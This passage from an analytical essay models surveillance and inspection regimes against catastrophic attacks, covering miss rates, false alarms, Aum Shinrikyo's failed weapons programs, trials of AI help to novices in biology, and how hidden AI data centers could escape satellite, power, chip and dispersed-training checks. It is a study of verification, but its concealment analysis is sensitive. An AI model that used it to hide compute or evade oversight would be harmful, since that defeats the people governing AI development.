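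The low end of Bostrom's guess, one person in a million, means about 8,000 potential city-destroyers among 8 billion people. If each of them tried once a year, a regime would have to stop all but about 1.3 attempts per million to keep the yearly risk of losing a city to 1 percent.

Even a 1 percent yearly risk compounds to 63 percent over a century. Keeping the century's risk to 1 percent would require a miss rate about a hundred times lower.

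| Attempts worldwide | Miss rate for a 1% risk per year | Miss rate for a 1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 8,000 a year | 1.3 in a million | 1.3 in 100 million |

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization would last if many people had the means to end it. To gauge roughly how many might one day have the skill, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years. If a million people had the means, each person's yearly chance of causing the disaster would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk over ten years to 1 percent. Sotos suspects that human nature makes this impossible.

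Surveillance could help, because the chance that someone causes a disaster is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that the regime misses them. If a million people had the technology and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be one attempt a year, and a miss rate of one in 1,000 would meet Sotos's target. Limiting how many people have the technology makes the police's task much easier, because fewer people would try to use it. In Sotos's model, if the number of people able to destroy a civilization grew by 1 percent a year, its median survival time would fall from 600 years to about 190.

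Nobody could confirm such reliability from experience alone. A regime with a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 years without one, so it would take about three centuries without a disaster to rule out a higher risk with 95 percent confidence. Testing the regime with staged attempts to evade it would be quicker. If it caught about 3,000 in a row, testers could conclude with the same confidence that it misses no more than one in 1,000. But confirming a miss rate of 1.3 in a million would take about 2.4 million attempts, and the people staging them might not behave like real attackers.

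### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts would probably come in waves. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, people everywhere would realize that one person could do it. If copycats raised the number of attempts from 10 a year to 1,000, a regime that missed one attempt in 1,000 would face a 63 percent chance each year that at least one succeeded, up from 1 percent.

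Misses may also share a cause. Suppose that 8,000 people try each year and the regime misses one attempt in 1,000 on average. If the misses are independent, about eight attacks succeed in a typical year. If they all come from a software fault that disables the regime in one year out of 1,000, all 8,000 attacks succeed in that year and none succeed in the others. For a weapon that needs only one success to end civilization, the shared fault is far less dangerous than independent misses. For city-destroying bombs, the shared fault could be worse, because civilization might survive about eight successful attacks a year but would not survive 8,000 in a single year.

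The average miss rate can also be low even when the regime often misses attempts by one group. Suppose it misses one in a million attempts by the public but half of those by its own officers. If officers made just one of the 8,000 attempts each year, the yearly risk of a miss would be about 50 percent, although the average miss rate would be only about 6 in 100,000.

### False alarms

A regime this sensitive would also flag innocent people. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, screening 8 billion people once would flag 8 million of them, or 1,000 for each of the 8,000 real plotters. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept a ratio of a hundred to one, but even that would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. The panopticon would also screen people continuously, and at 0.1 percent a day it would flag the average person about once every three years.

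The problem gets worse if plotters are rarer. With only ten in the world, a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would mean 800,000 innocent people flagged for each plotter, and reducing that to a hundred would require a rate of about one in 8 million. So if plotters are few, the regime can tolerate missing a larger share of them, but almost everyone it accuses will be innocent.

Successive checks reduce false alarms. If the panopticon's officers cleared 99 percent of the innocent people by questioning them, and its inspectors cleared 99 percent of the rest, the 8 million false alarms would fall to 80,000 and then to 800. There would then be one innocent person for every ten plotters, and most frightened governments would accept a far worse ratio.

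A plotter needs to fool only one of the checks to escape. If the officer and the inspector each wrongly clear 1 percent of plotters, about 2 percent go free even when the software has flagged them all. That is roughly 16,000 times the miss rate allowed for 8,000 attempts a year. The authorities could instead act whenever either of two detectors raised an alarm. Two independent detectors that each missed one plotter in 1,000 would together miss one in a million, but they would produce nearly twice as many false alarms as one detector alone. Real checks are rarely independent, since a plausible cover story may satisfy both the officer and the inspector.

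Checks also take time. If the conversation takes ten minutes and the inspector needs two hours to arrive and look around, a twenty-minute plot leaves time only for the conversation. The authorities could restrict suspects first and investigate afterwards. Bostrom mentions a mild version, which would bar people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment and materials without jailing them. A false alarm would then do much less harm, but this works only if the attack requires something the authorities can withhold.

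### How many people would try

Bostrom's figure of one in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is a judgment rather than a count. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of people would decide to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's figure is higher partly because it covers people willing to destroy one city, a less extreme aim.

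Kallenborn and Ackerman expect groups that aim to destroy humanity to be rarer than individuals who do, because a group's members usually have to share an ideology that calls for it. They identify three plausible ideologies: apocalyptic religion, extreme environmentalism, and the belief that reducing suffering matters above all else, which could imply that nobody should exist. One environmental group, RISE, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small enlightened elite. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the belief about reducing suffering. They find that terrorists' ambitions to destroy humanity have far exceeded their abilities, and they consider success extremely unlikely in the near to medium term.

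Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, likewise excludes most terrorists, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have united Ireland by wiping out humanity. But Torres adds that some people might become dangerous only once the means were widely available. Someone who would never spend ten years building a weapon might spend an afternoon on it, so the small number of past attempts may be a poor guide to a world of "easy nukes". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which the wish to destroy humanity also spreads, but no data support it.

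A disaster could also happen without malice. In Torres's example, 500 people have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is 99 percent. Software that looked for hostile preparations would miss most such accidents, because there would be none to find.

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

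The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that wanted to bring about an apocalypse and had the money to try. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), draws on interviews with the cult's former leaders and letters from them. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes that study's findings on the cult's biological weapons program, the largest by any non-state group known at the time.

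By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological program had done doctoral work in virology. Members carried out biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, apparently without harming anyone. The cult then turned to the nerve agent sarin, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

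The police stopped none of the biological attacks, and people survived because the weapons did not work. When neighbors complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

If *c* is the chance that an attempt works when nobody stops it, the yearly risk is about *N* × *m* × *c*. If only one in a hundred unstopped attempts would work, a regime facing 8,000 attempts a year could miss about 130 per million, instead of 1.3, with the same yearly risk.

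Bleek attributes the cult's failure to its bungling as much as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might do better. The cult also kept trying after it failed, so one determined group can account for many attempts. Only about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often probably without knowing the facilities' purpose. This weakens Kallenborn and Ackerman's reason for expecting such groups to be rare, since most of the helpers need not share the aim.

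*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. No such attack has happened in the 31 years since the subway attack. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it does not show that the risk is tiny. Even if the risk were 5 percent a year, the world would have about a one-in-five chance of going 31 years without an attack.

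### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

In a comment that Hanson quotes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Sandberg notes that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the trend disappears once cost and support teams are included, which supports Hanson's doubt that small groups are becoming more dangerous.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a stronger claim in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, that one person acting alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Kelly asked weapons experts and looked through lists of mass killers, and found no individual who had killed more than hundreds of people. The September 11 attacks killed about 150 people per hijacker. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or at most about three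 per worker. Kelly's explanation is that more powerful weapons need more helpers, who tend to resist using them for mass murder.

The Manhattan Project figure, however, measures the work of inventing the bomb, which a single aircrew could then drop. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly points out that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. Kelly's argument is strongest for weapons that attackers have to develop themselves, where Aum's failures support it.

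AI could weaken this protection by replacing the helpers. Kelly considers this possible in an updated version of the essay, but expects society to use the same AI to block attackers. Researchers can test whether this replacement has begun by comparing people who work with AI to those who work without it.

AI already makes novices much better at computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

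Laboratory studies have shown much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomized trial of its kind, had 153 participants and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as successful across its laboratory tasks. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all. A pilot study with ten beginners, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was also inconclusive.

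Even a modest gain could matter if it applied to every stage of a project. If an attack required five difficult steps and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. The large trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026. And novices may be the wrong people to study, because experts have less to learn before they become dangerous. In tests Anthropic published in 2026, biologists with doctorates planned a hypothetical catastrophe considerably better with AI than with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. No published trial appears to have tested experts in a laboratory.

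The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that major developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Of 375 specialized biological AI tools in one survey, only 3 percent had any safeguards. The evidence so far suggests that AI is raising *c*, the chance that an attempt works, but it does not yet suggest that AI lets a beginner succeed where Aum failed.

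### Surviving some failures

The regime must be most reliable against weapons that need to succeed only once. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and considers it about equally likely that the toll would be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold for devastation now corresponds to about 1.2 billion deaths. The table gives the miss rate at which the chance of reaching that threshold within a year would be 1 percent, assuming 8,000 people tried independently and every attempt worked unless the regime stopped it.

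| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed for devastation | Misses allowed per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 140,000 |
| 10 million | 120 | 12,000 |
| 100 million | 12 | 680 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 19 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1.3 |

The allowed miss rate varies by a factor of about 100,000, far more than any likely improvement in cameras or software. A regime that missed one attempt in 1,000 would almost certainly prevent devastation if each successful attempt killed ten million people or fewer. At a hundred million deaths per success, it would face an 11 percent risk of devastation each year, and at a billion it would almost certainly fail within the first year.

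Avoiding devastation in this sense is a very low standard. The top row allows more than 1,100 successful attacks in a year, with over a billion deaths. An older model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, uses an even lower standard, avoiding extinction. In this model, ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. Humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, but only because the number of attackers falls as the population shrinks. By a rough calculation, births would offset deaths from attacks at a population of around 300,000.

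Defenses that reduce the deaths from each attack can help as much as a large improvement in surveillance. Cutting those deaths tenfold moves a weapon up one row of the table, which lets the regime miss between 12 and 37 times as many attempts. Bostrom favors speeding up work on such defenses, including outbreak monitoring, public health services and air filters. They also work without anyone being accused, so the police could set a less sensitive alarm.

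However, a defense has to be in place before the attack. Sotos points out that unless people are already vaccinated, doctors must detect an outbreak and identify its cause, and manufacturers may then have to produce billions of doses of a remedy, all before the disease takes hold. Leaders must also decide in time to use it. Each new pathogen might require a different remedy, so measures that work against many diseases, such as air filters, look especially valuable.

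Attackers might also target the defenses. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an "existential spoiler" and think it would often take only modest skill, although it would cause a catastrophe only if it happened during some other grave danger. They recommend keeping backups, because sabotaging the only factory making a vaccine during a pandemic could kill millions, while sabotaging one of ten would do much less harm.

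## How the size of a forbidden project affects the chance of finding it

Inspectors usually find large projects more easily than small ones. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 100 megawatts, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) compares to the power used by 80,000 households. Its owner has to buy the chips, connect the site to the grid, install cooling and hire people to run it. Each step leaves an observable trace. A cluster of 100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, no more than many businesses with large refrigerators, and a few people could run it.

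### Signatures and lookalikes

A strong signature helps only if few innocent sites share it. If a satellite search wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent sites that do, inspectors would make about ten wasted visits if there were 1,000 such sites, and 10,000 if there were a million. The agreement by Scher and colleagues limits challenge inspections to 20 a year, which would be enough in the first case but far too few in the second.

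A second test would reduce wasted visits if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. But shrinking a project tends to weaken all its physical signatures together, so a second test adds the least for small projects, which inspectors most need help finding.

Governments can also use registration to reduce the number of lookalikes they have to investigate, even though violators are unlikely to register. If the owners of 990 out of 1,000 similar sites register them and let inspectors in, only ten remain to investigate.

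### Where the search for hidden data centers fails

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how easily the authorities could find data centers of four sizes. They measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. The table summarizes their reasoning for sites that nobody has tried to hide, and the last column gives the effect of concealment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellite images | Power records | People and documents | If the operator hides the site |
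|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | Very large load, but some other industries have similar ones | Many traces | Hard to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | Visible to the power company, but not distinctive | Fewer traces | Authorities could not rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unreliable | Similar to a large hospital or hotel | Few traces | A search would probably fail |
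| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive feature | Similar to very many ordinary businesses | Very few traces | A search would probably fail |

Satellite images mainly reveal a data center's cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks odd. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, the data center fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

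A very large load in power records does not prove that somebody is training AI. Unlike most businesses, data centers use a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, and many other businesses use as much.

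Employees, building permits and sales records become gradually less informative as a site shrinks, because fewer people work there and fewer outsiders take an interest. These sources have no comparable cutoff in size below which they stop being useful.

Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think the operator of a project of any size could defeat power monitoring fairly easily. Power monitoring also requires the local power company to cooperate, and a government can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace, so satellites are the easiest method to use against an unwilling state. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are unsuitable for searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how much the best intelligence agencies could achieve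 with all these methods combined, and the agencies do not publish that.

### The 10-megawatt line

The claim that satellites can detect data centers above 10 megawatts but often miss smaller ones rests on one classifier, a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

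Four sites are a very small sample, and even a program that could find half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection threshold could be well below 10. The physical argument is better evidence for a threshold in this range, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

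Some much larger sites lack the usual signs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers recognize AI data centers by outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, taken together. Yet Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

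A fixed power limit in megawatts allows more computing as chips become more efficient. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.475 million H100 chips and 1,246 megawatts of power capacity for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would support the equivalent of about 11,800 H100s, and later chips will presumably raise that number.

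Whether satellites can detect small enough sites depends on how much computation a treaty forbids. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to perform 10^24 operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose. They would reach 10^25 in 12 days and 10^27 in a little over three years. Satellites might therefore help a great deal with a ban that started at 10^27 operations, provided nobody hid the site. They could not enforce a limit of 10^24 on their own, and any limit will have to fall as training requires fewer operations.

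### Smaller clusters take longer

A smaller cluster is harder to notice on any one day, but it needs more days to finish the same work. A training run of 10^24 operations would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100s and about 117 days on 100.

Suppose the authorities have a 1 percent chance per day of discovering the larger cluster. Over 12 days, their chance of finding it is about 11 percent. If the smaller cluster is ten times as hard to discover on a given day, the chance over 117 days is also about 11 percent, so the operator gains nothing by shrinking the cluster. If it is a hundred times as hard to discover, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But if the daily chance stays at 1 percent, because the risk comes from an untrustworthy partner rather than from the cluster's heat or power use, the total rises to 69 percent.

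Shrinking a project therefore protects the people behind it only if the daily chance of discovery falls faster than the project slows down. The chance of discovery through satellite images probably does fall faster, since projects below a certain size don't have the most distinctive cooling equipment. Whether the chance of discovery through human sources also does depends on how many people leave the project when it shrinks.

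Large projects also give the authorities more warning, and so a better chance of stopping them. Satellites can show workers clearing land and putting up roofs, often months before anyone switches on a chip. The largest data centers take more than a few weeks to build, even at the fastest pace, whereas a container full of chips may need hardly any construction.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

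Investigators can also trace the chips, but it is much easier to find out who bought a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them, but its catalog of data centers accounted for only 15 percent of the total.

The 20.2 million figure is probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

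Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster cannot contain more chips than are missing, so the largest could have at most roughly a million H100-equivalents.

That is a very loose bound. A secret cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be larger than all but two of the world's known AI data centers and would need around 1,000 megawatts. But chip records, which limit the total, become more useful when combined with satellite images, because satellites limit how much can be in one place. If satellites reliably found every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, anyone who wanted to hide a million would need at least 100 separate sites.

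Public records are not accurate enough to establish the bound with confidence. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that a correction in April 2026 lowered the estimated total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, because some of the computing capacity attributed to "Other" owners belonged to Oracle. The error was about as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to serial numbers and company accounts would count chips more accurately, and they would need to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, so the same percentage error covers more chips each year.

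Many chips are also outside working data centers for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were operating only about 16 million, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. By this estimate, inspectors who visited every working data center in the world would have missed about 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of which might be in warehouses, on trucks or waiting to be installed.

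Knowing who bought the chips does not prove that the buyer still has them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In one alleged case, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown in court that the other chips, about 50,000, went to China.

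Megaspeed and one other alleged scheme account for about 89 percent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. This could be because large operations are responsible for most chip diversion, or because small ones are rarely discovered. The list is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it includes only discovered cases. Epoch AI assumes that these represent between 10 and 80 percent of the total.

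A large purchase can also attract attention without exposing the violation. One smuggler's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia required a site inspection to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts the order among the alleged diversions.

Comparing separate records would make such discrepancies easier to notice. Epoch AI's newer estimates from customs records suggest that about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China. Epoch's ownership records attributed just over 5 percent of capacity to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because customs records show where chips went rather than who owns them, and the two estimates cover different periods. But it would give an inspector a reason to ask which chips appear in only one set of records.

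### What newer catalogs have located

Open research has located far more AI hardware since the 15 percent estimate. That figure seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had cataloged 99 sites, which it estimated to contain 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

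This is impressive for researchers with no power to inspect buildings, but we can learn little from it about hidden sites. Epoch AI finds most data centers through news reports, company announcements and earlier research, and then examines satellite images and permits. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in a Mississippi county, Epoch AI located the data center by searching that county for buildings that resembled another Amazon site. Epoch AI also prioritizes large sites and acknowledges that it may be missing many under 100 megawatts, which is ten times the threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten set.

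*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. The evidence supports this more modest use better than it supports searching for secret sites. Analysts who know where to look can watch construction and estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's cooling estimates were nearly exact in the two cases where it could compare them with the true capacity.

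### Dispersed computing

Developers no longer have to put all their chips in one place. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several distant data centers, from decentralized training, in which many contributors pool their computers without anyone in overall charge. Companies have trained leading models such as GPT-4.5 across several data centers. Start-ups have trained much smaller models on chips on different continents, but those models performed worse than ordinary models of similar size.

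New training methods make it possible to spread the chips across many sites by greatly reducing how much data they have to exchange. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods do not reduce the amount of computing a model needs. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices whether they stand in one building or in a hundred. Dispersal therefore removes the most visible sign of a project, the large building, but the project still has to make a large purchase. It also needs more sites, more equipment and probably more people, which cost money and create more chances of being discovered.

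Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that some developers may arrange their hardware to stay outside the registration rules, so regulators must plan for dispersed projects. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

Most of these measures work on the project as a whole rather than on individual sites. An employee may know about every site, an accountant can follow the money that pays for all of them, and a chip register shows how many chips are missing however widely their owner has spread them. Limits on memory help by covering clusters that a rule based only on speed could exempt. Training a large model takes a lot of memory as well as fast chips, so some of those clusters could be more useful than their speed suggests.

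*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over relying on finding secret data centers, partly because several data centers can increasingly act as one. It recommends monitoring both chips and data centers, and warns that inspectors may have to cover even fairly small sites if a well-resourced government is trying to cheat.

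Decentralized training also makes a project harder to stop. Inspectors who find an illegal cluster in one building can have its power cut off, but a network without a central operator might keep training after losing some of its members. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no training network was fully decentralized, though some developers were aiming for that.

### Four technologies compared

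AI clusters are easier to find than some dangerous projects and harder to identify than others. The table compares them with uranium enrichment plants, biology laboratories and software.

| Activity | Size | What makes it distinctive | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Industrial plant | Uranium, specialized machines, traces of enriched material | Few |
| Large AI cluster | Industrial site using 10 megawatts or more | Thousands of specialized chips, cooling, power use | Hundreds or thousands of legal data centers |
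| Biology laboratory | A room or a few rooms | The organisms and DNA inside | Very many hospital, university and company laboratories |
| Software | A file on a computer | Its contents, or the effects of using it | Almost any computer |

An enrichment plant can be hard to detect from outside. Modern plants use centrifuges, which need far less electricity than the older gaseous diffusion process, so power use and heat may not reveal them. But the machines and the material have few other uses, and very few organizations have a legitimate reason to own them, so an innocent explanation is hard to sustain once inspectors get inside.

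A large AI cluster is easy to see, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips, cooling and electricity as a legal one. To tell them apart, inspectors have to examine the computation itself.

A biological weapons project is harder to find because it can fit in a small laboratory that looks the same from the street as one developing a vaccine. Much of the equipment is also the same, and the difference may be the contents of a few tubes. An order for dangerous DNA is therefore an especially useful signature, because it is one of the few steps that distinguish the project before anyone gets hurt.

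Software has hardly any physical signature. A copy of an AI model stored on a home computer gives off no more heat than a collection of films. The authorities can look for the cluster that trained the model, or for the damage when someone misuses it, but they have little to observe between training and misuse.

In these four cases, the chance of finding a forbidden project depends more on how many legitimate facilities resemble it than on its size. A centrifuge plant could use much less power than a data center and still be far easier to identify during an inspection.

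### Large projects that blend in and small ones that do not

A large project can be hard to recognize inside a large legal industry. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalog have 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for their computers. A forbidden 100-megawatt cluster would be less than 1 percent of that, and on a satellite image it would look like any other data center. Epoch AI often cannot determine which company is using a site, even when it knows the location, owner and approximate number of chips. The same problem would arise under a treaty that stopped training of new models but let companies keep running old ones, because the large data centers would remain.

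Small projects sometimes come to light because a participant talks, and each extra participant adds to the risk. If each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of informing the authorities, the chance that somebody does so within a year is 63 percent with 100 participants and still about 10 percent with ten. An informant may be by far the authorities' best chance of finding a site too small for satellites to recognize.

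The chance that someone will reveal a project depends on its members' loyalty as well as their number. Ten members of a close-knit cult may keep a secret better than three employees who dislike their boss, though a reward or an offer of asylum could persuade someone in either group to talk. Someone working alone has no accomplices who might talk, so the most likely witnesses are suppliers, neighbors and relatives. They may notice something odd without knowing what it means, like the people who complained about the smell from Aum Shinrikyo's building.

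## Whether watchers or evaders gain more from adapting

Smugglers change their routes when police start watching a port, and the police must then decide which port to watch next. A regime's miss rate therefore depends on how quickly each side responds to the other. Researchers have studied such contests since the early 1960s, when the American government commissioned work on arms control inspections.

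### When inspections deter

Suppose a violator gains *G* if not caught and loses *S* if caught. An inspector visits with probability *q* and detects a violation during a visit with probability *d*. The chance of being caught is therefore *qd*, and the violator's expected gain is (1 − *qd*)*G* − *qdS*. Violating has no expected benefit if *qd* is at least *G* / (*G* + *S*).

Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms control treaties in *Applications of Inspection Games*. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a violation. An inspector with a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation during a visit would then need to make only one in five possible visits.

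False alarms weaken this effect because people who obey the rules can lose too. If the inspector always visits, wrongly accuses an innocent party with probability *a*, and that party loses *f* from each false accusation, the required chance of capture rises to (*G* + *a* × *f*) / (*G* + *S*). In the example above, if one inspection in five produced a false accusation and the accused lost five times *G*, the required chance of capture would double to 20 percent.

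*S* has no effect on an undeterrable actor, so the threshold becomes *G* / *G*, or 1, which means certain capture. Inspections can still intercept the attack, but they miss it with probability 1 − *qd*. The 10 percent chance of capture that deterred an ordinary violator would let through nine in ten attempts by people who don't care about the penalty.

Even ordinary violators can lower *q* for themselves. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus calculates that the inspectors were checking passengers about as often as the theory recommends. They fell short partly because regular fare-dodgers often recognized them before they could check tickets.

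### A limited number of inspections

Inspectors rarely have the resources to visit all the time. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for RAND, the mathematician Melvin Dresher considers an inspector who has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods. The other party may violate the agreement once, and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The inspector scores 1 for a catch, −1 for a missed violation and 0 if the other party complies throughout.

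If both sides play as well as possible, the inspector's average score is

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*.

With one inspection and two periods, this gives −1 / (1 + 2), or −1/3. If the inspector visits in the first period with probability *p*, a party that violates immediately gives the inspector an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A party that waits violates in the second period if the inspector has already used the visit and complies otherwise, so the inspector averages −*p*. The inspector does best at *p* = 1/3, where both averages equal −1/3. The other party's best strategy is to violate in the first period with probability 1/3. When both follow these strategies, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine and misses one four times in nine, and the other party complies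 the remaining four times.

With three inspections over ten periods, the inspector's score is −84/176, or about −0.48. Someone who violates in the first period has about a 26 percent chance of being caught, slightly below the 30 percent of periods the inspector can cover. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) extends the game to repeated violations, such as thefts of nuclear material that eventually yield enough for a bomb. If the inspector loses one point for each successful theft and the thief steals as often as possible, the score for the same three inspections falls to about −1.19.

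Part of the violator's advantage comes from seeing the inspections. If the violator could not tell whether an inspection had happened, the inspector's score would improve from −1/3 to 0 in the small game and from −0.48 to −0.40 in the larger one.

That kind of secrecy does not help against an actor who cannot be deterred. If a caught violator loses nothing, von Stengel's formulas give a success rate of (*n* − *m*) / *n* for *m* inspections in *n* periods, whether or not the violator can see the inspections. With three inspections in ten periods, the attacker succeeds 70 percent of the time. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would require inspecting 999 of every 1,000 periods, which is effectively continuous monitoring.

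Inspectors can gain by announcing their strategy when the other party fears a penalty. von Stengel finds that if the inspector credibly commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, but has every reason to cheat once they run out. The AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has this weakness because it caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. A government that had received 20 would know that no more challenge inspections could come until the following year, although it would still face routine inspections and foreign intelligence agencies.

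Dresher's game keeps the inspection method fixed, but real violators also learn to defeat methods. In *An essay on complex problems and simple solutions*, the sociologist Gary Marx says it is a common mistake to believe that people under surveillance will stay passive. He expects most controls to lose effect over time as people find ways around them. He is generalizing from decades of observation, and some long contests provide numbers to test his claim.

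### Drug testing in sport

Athletes have been evading drug tests for decades, and testers have kept improving the tests. To find out how many athletes dope without being caught, researchers need an estimate of doping that does not depend on the tests.

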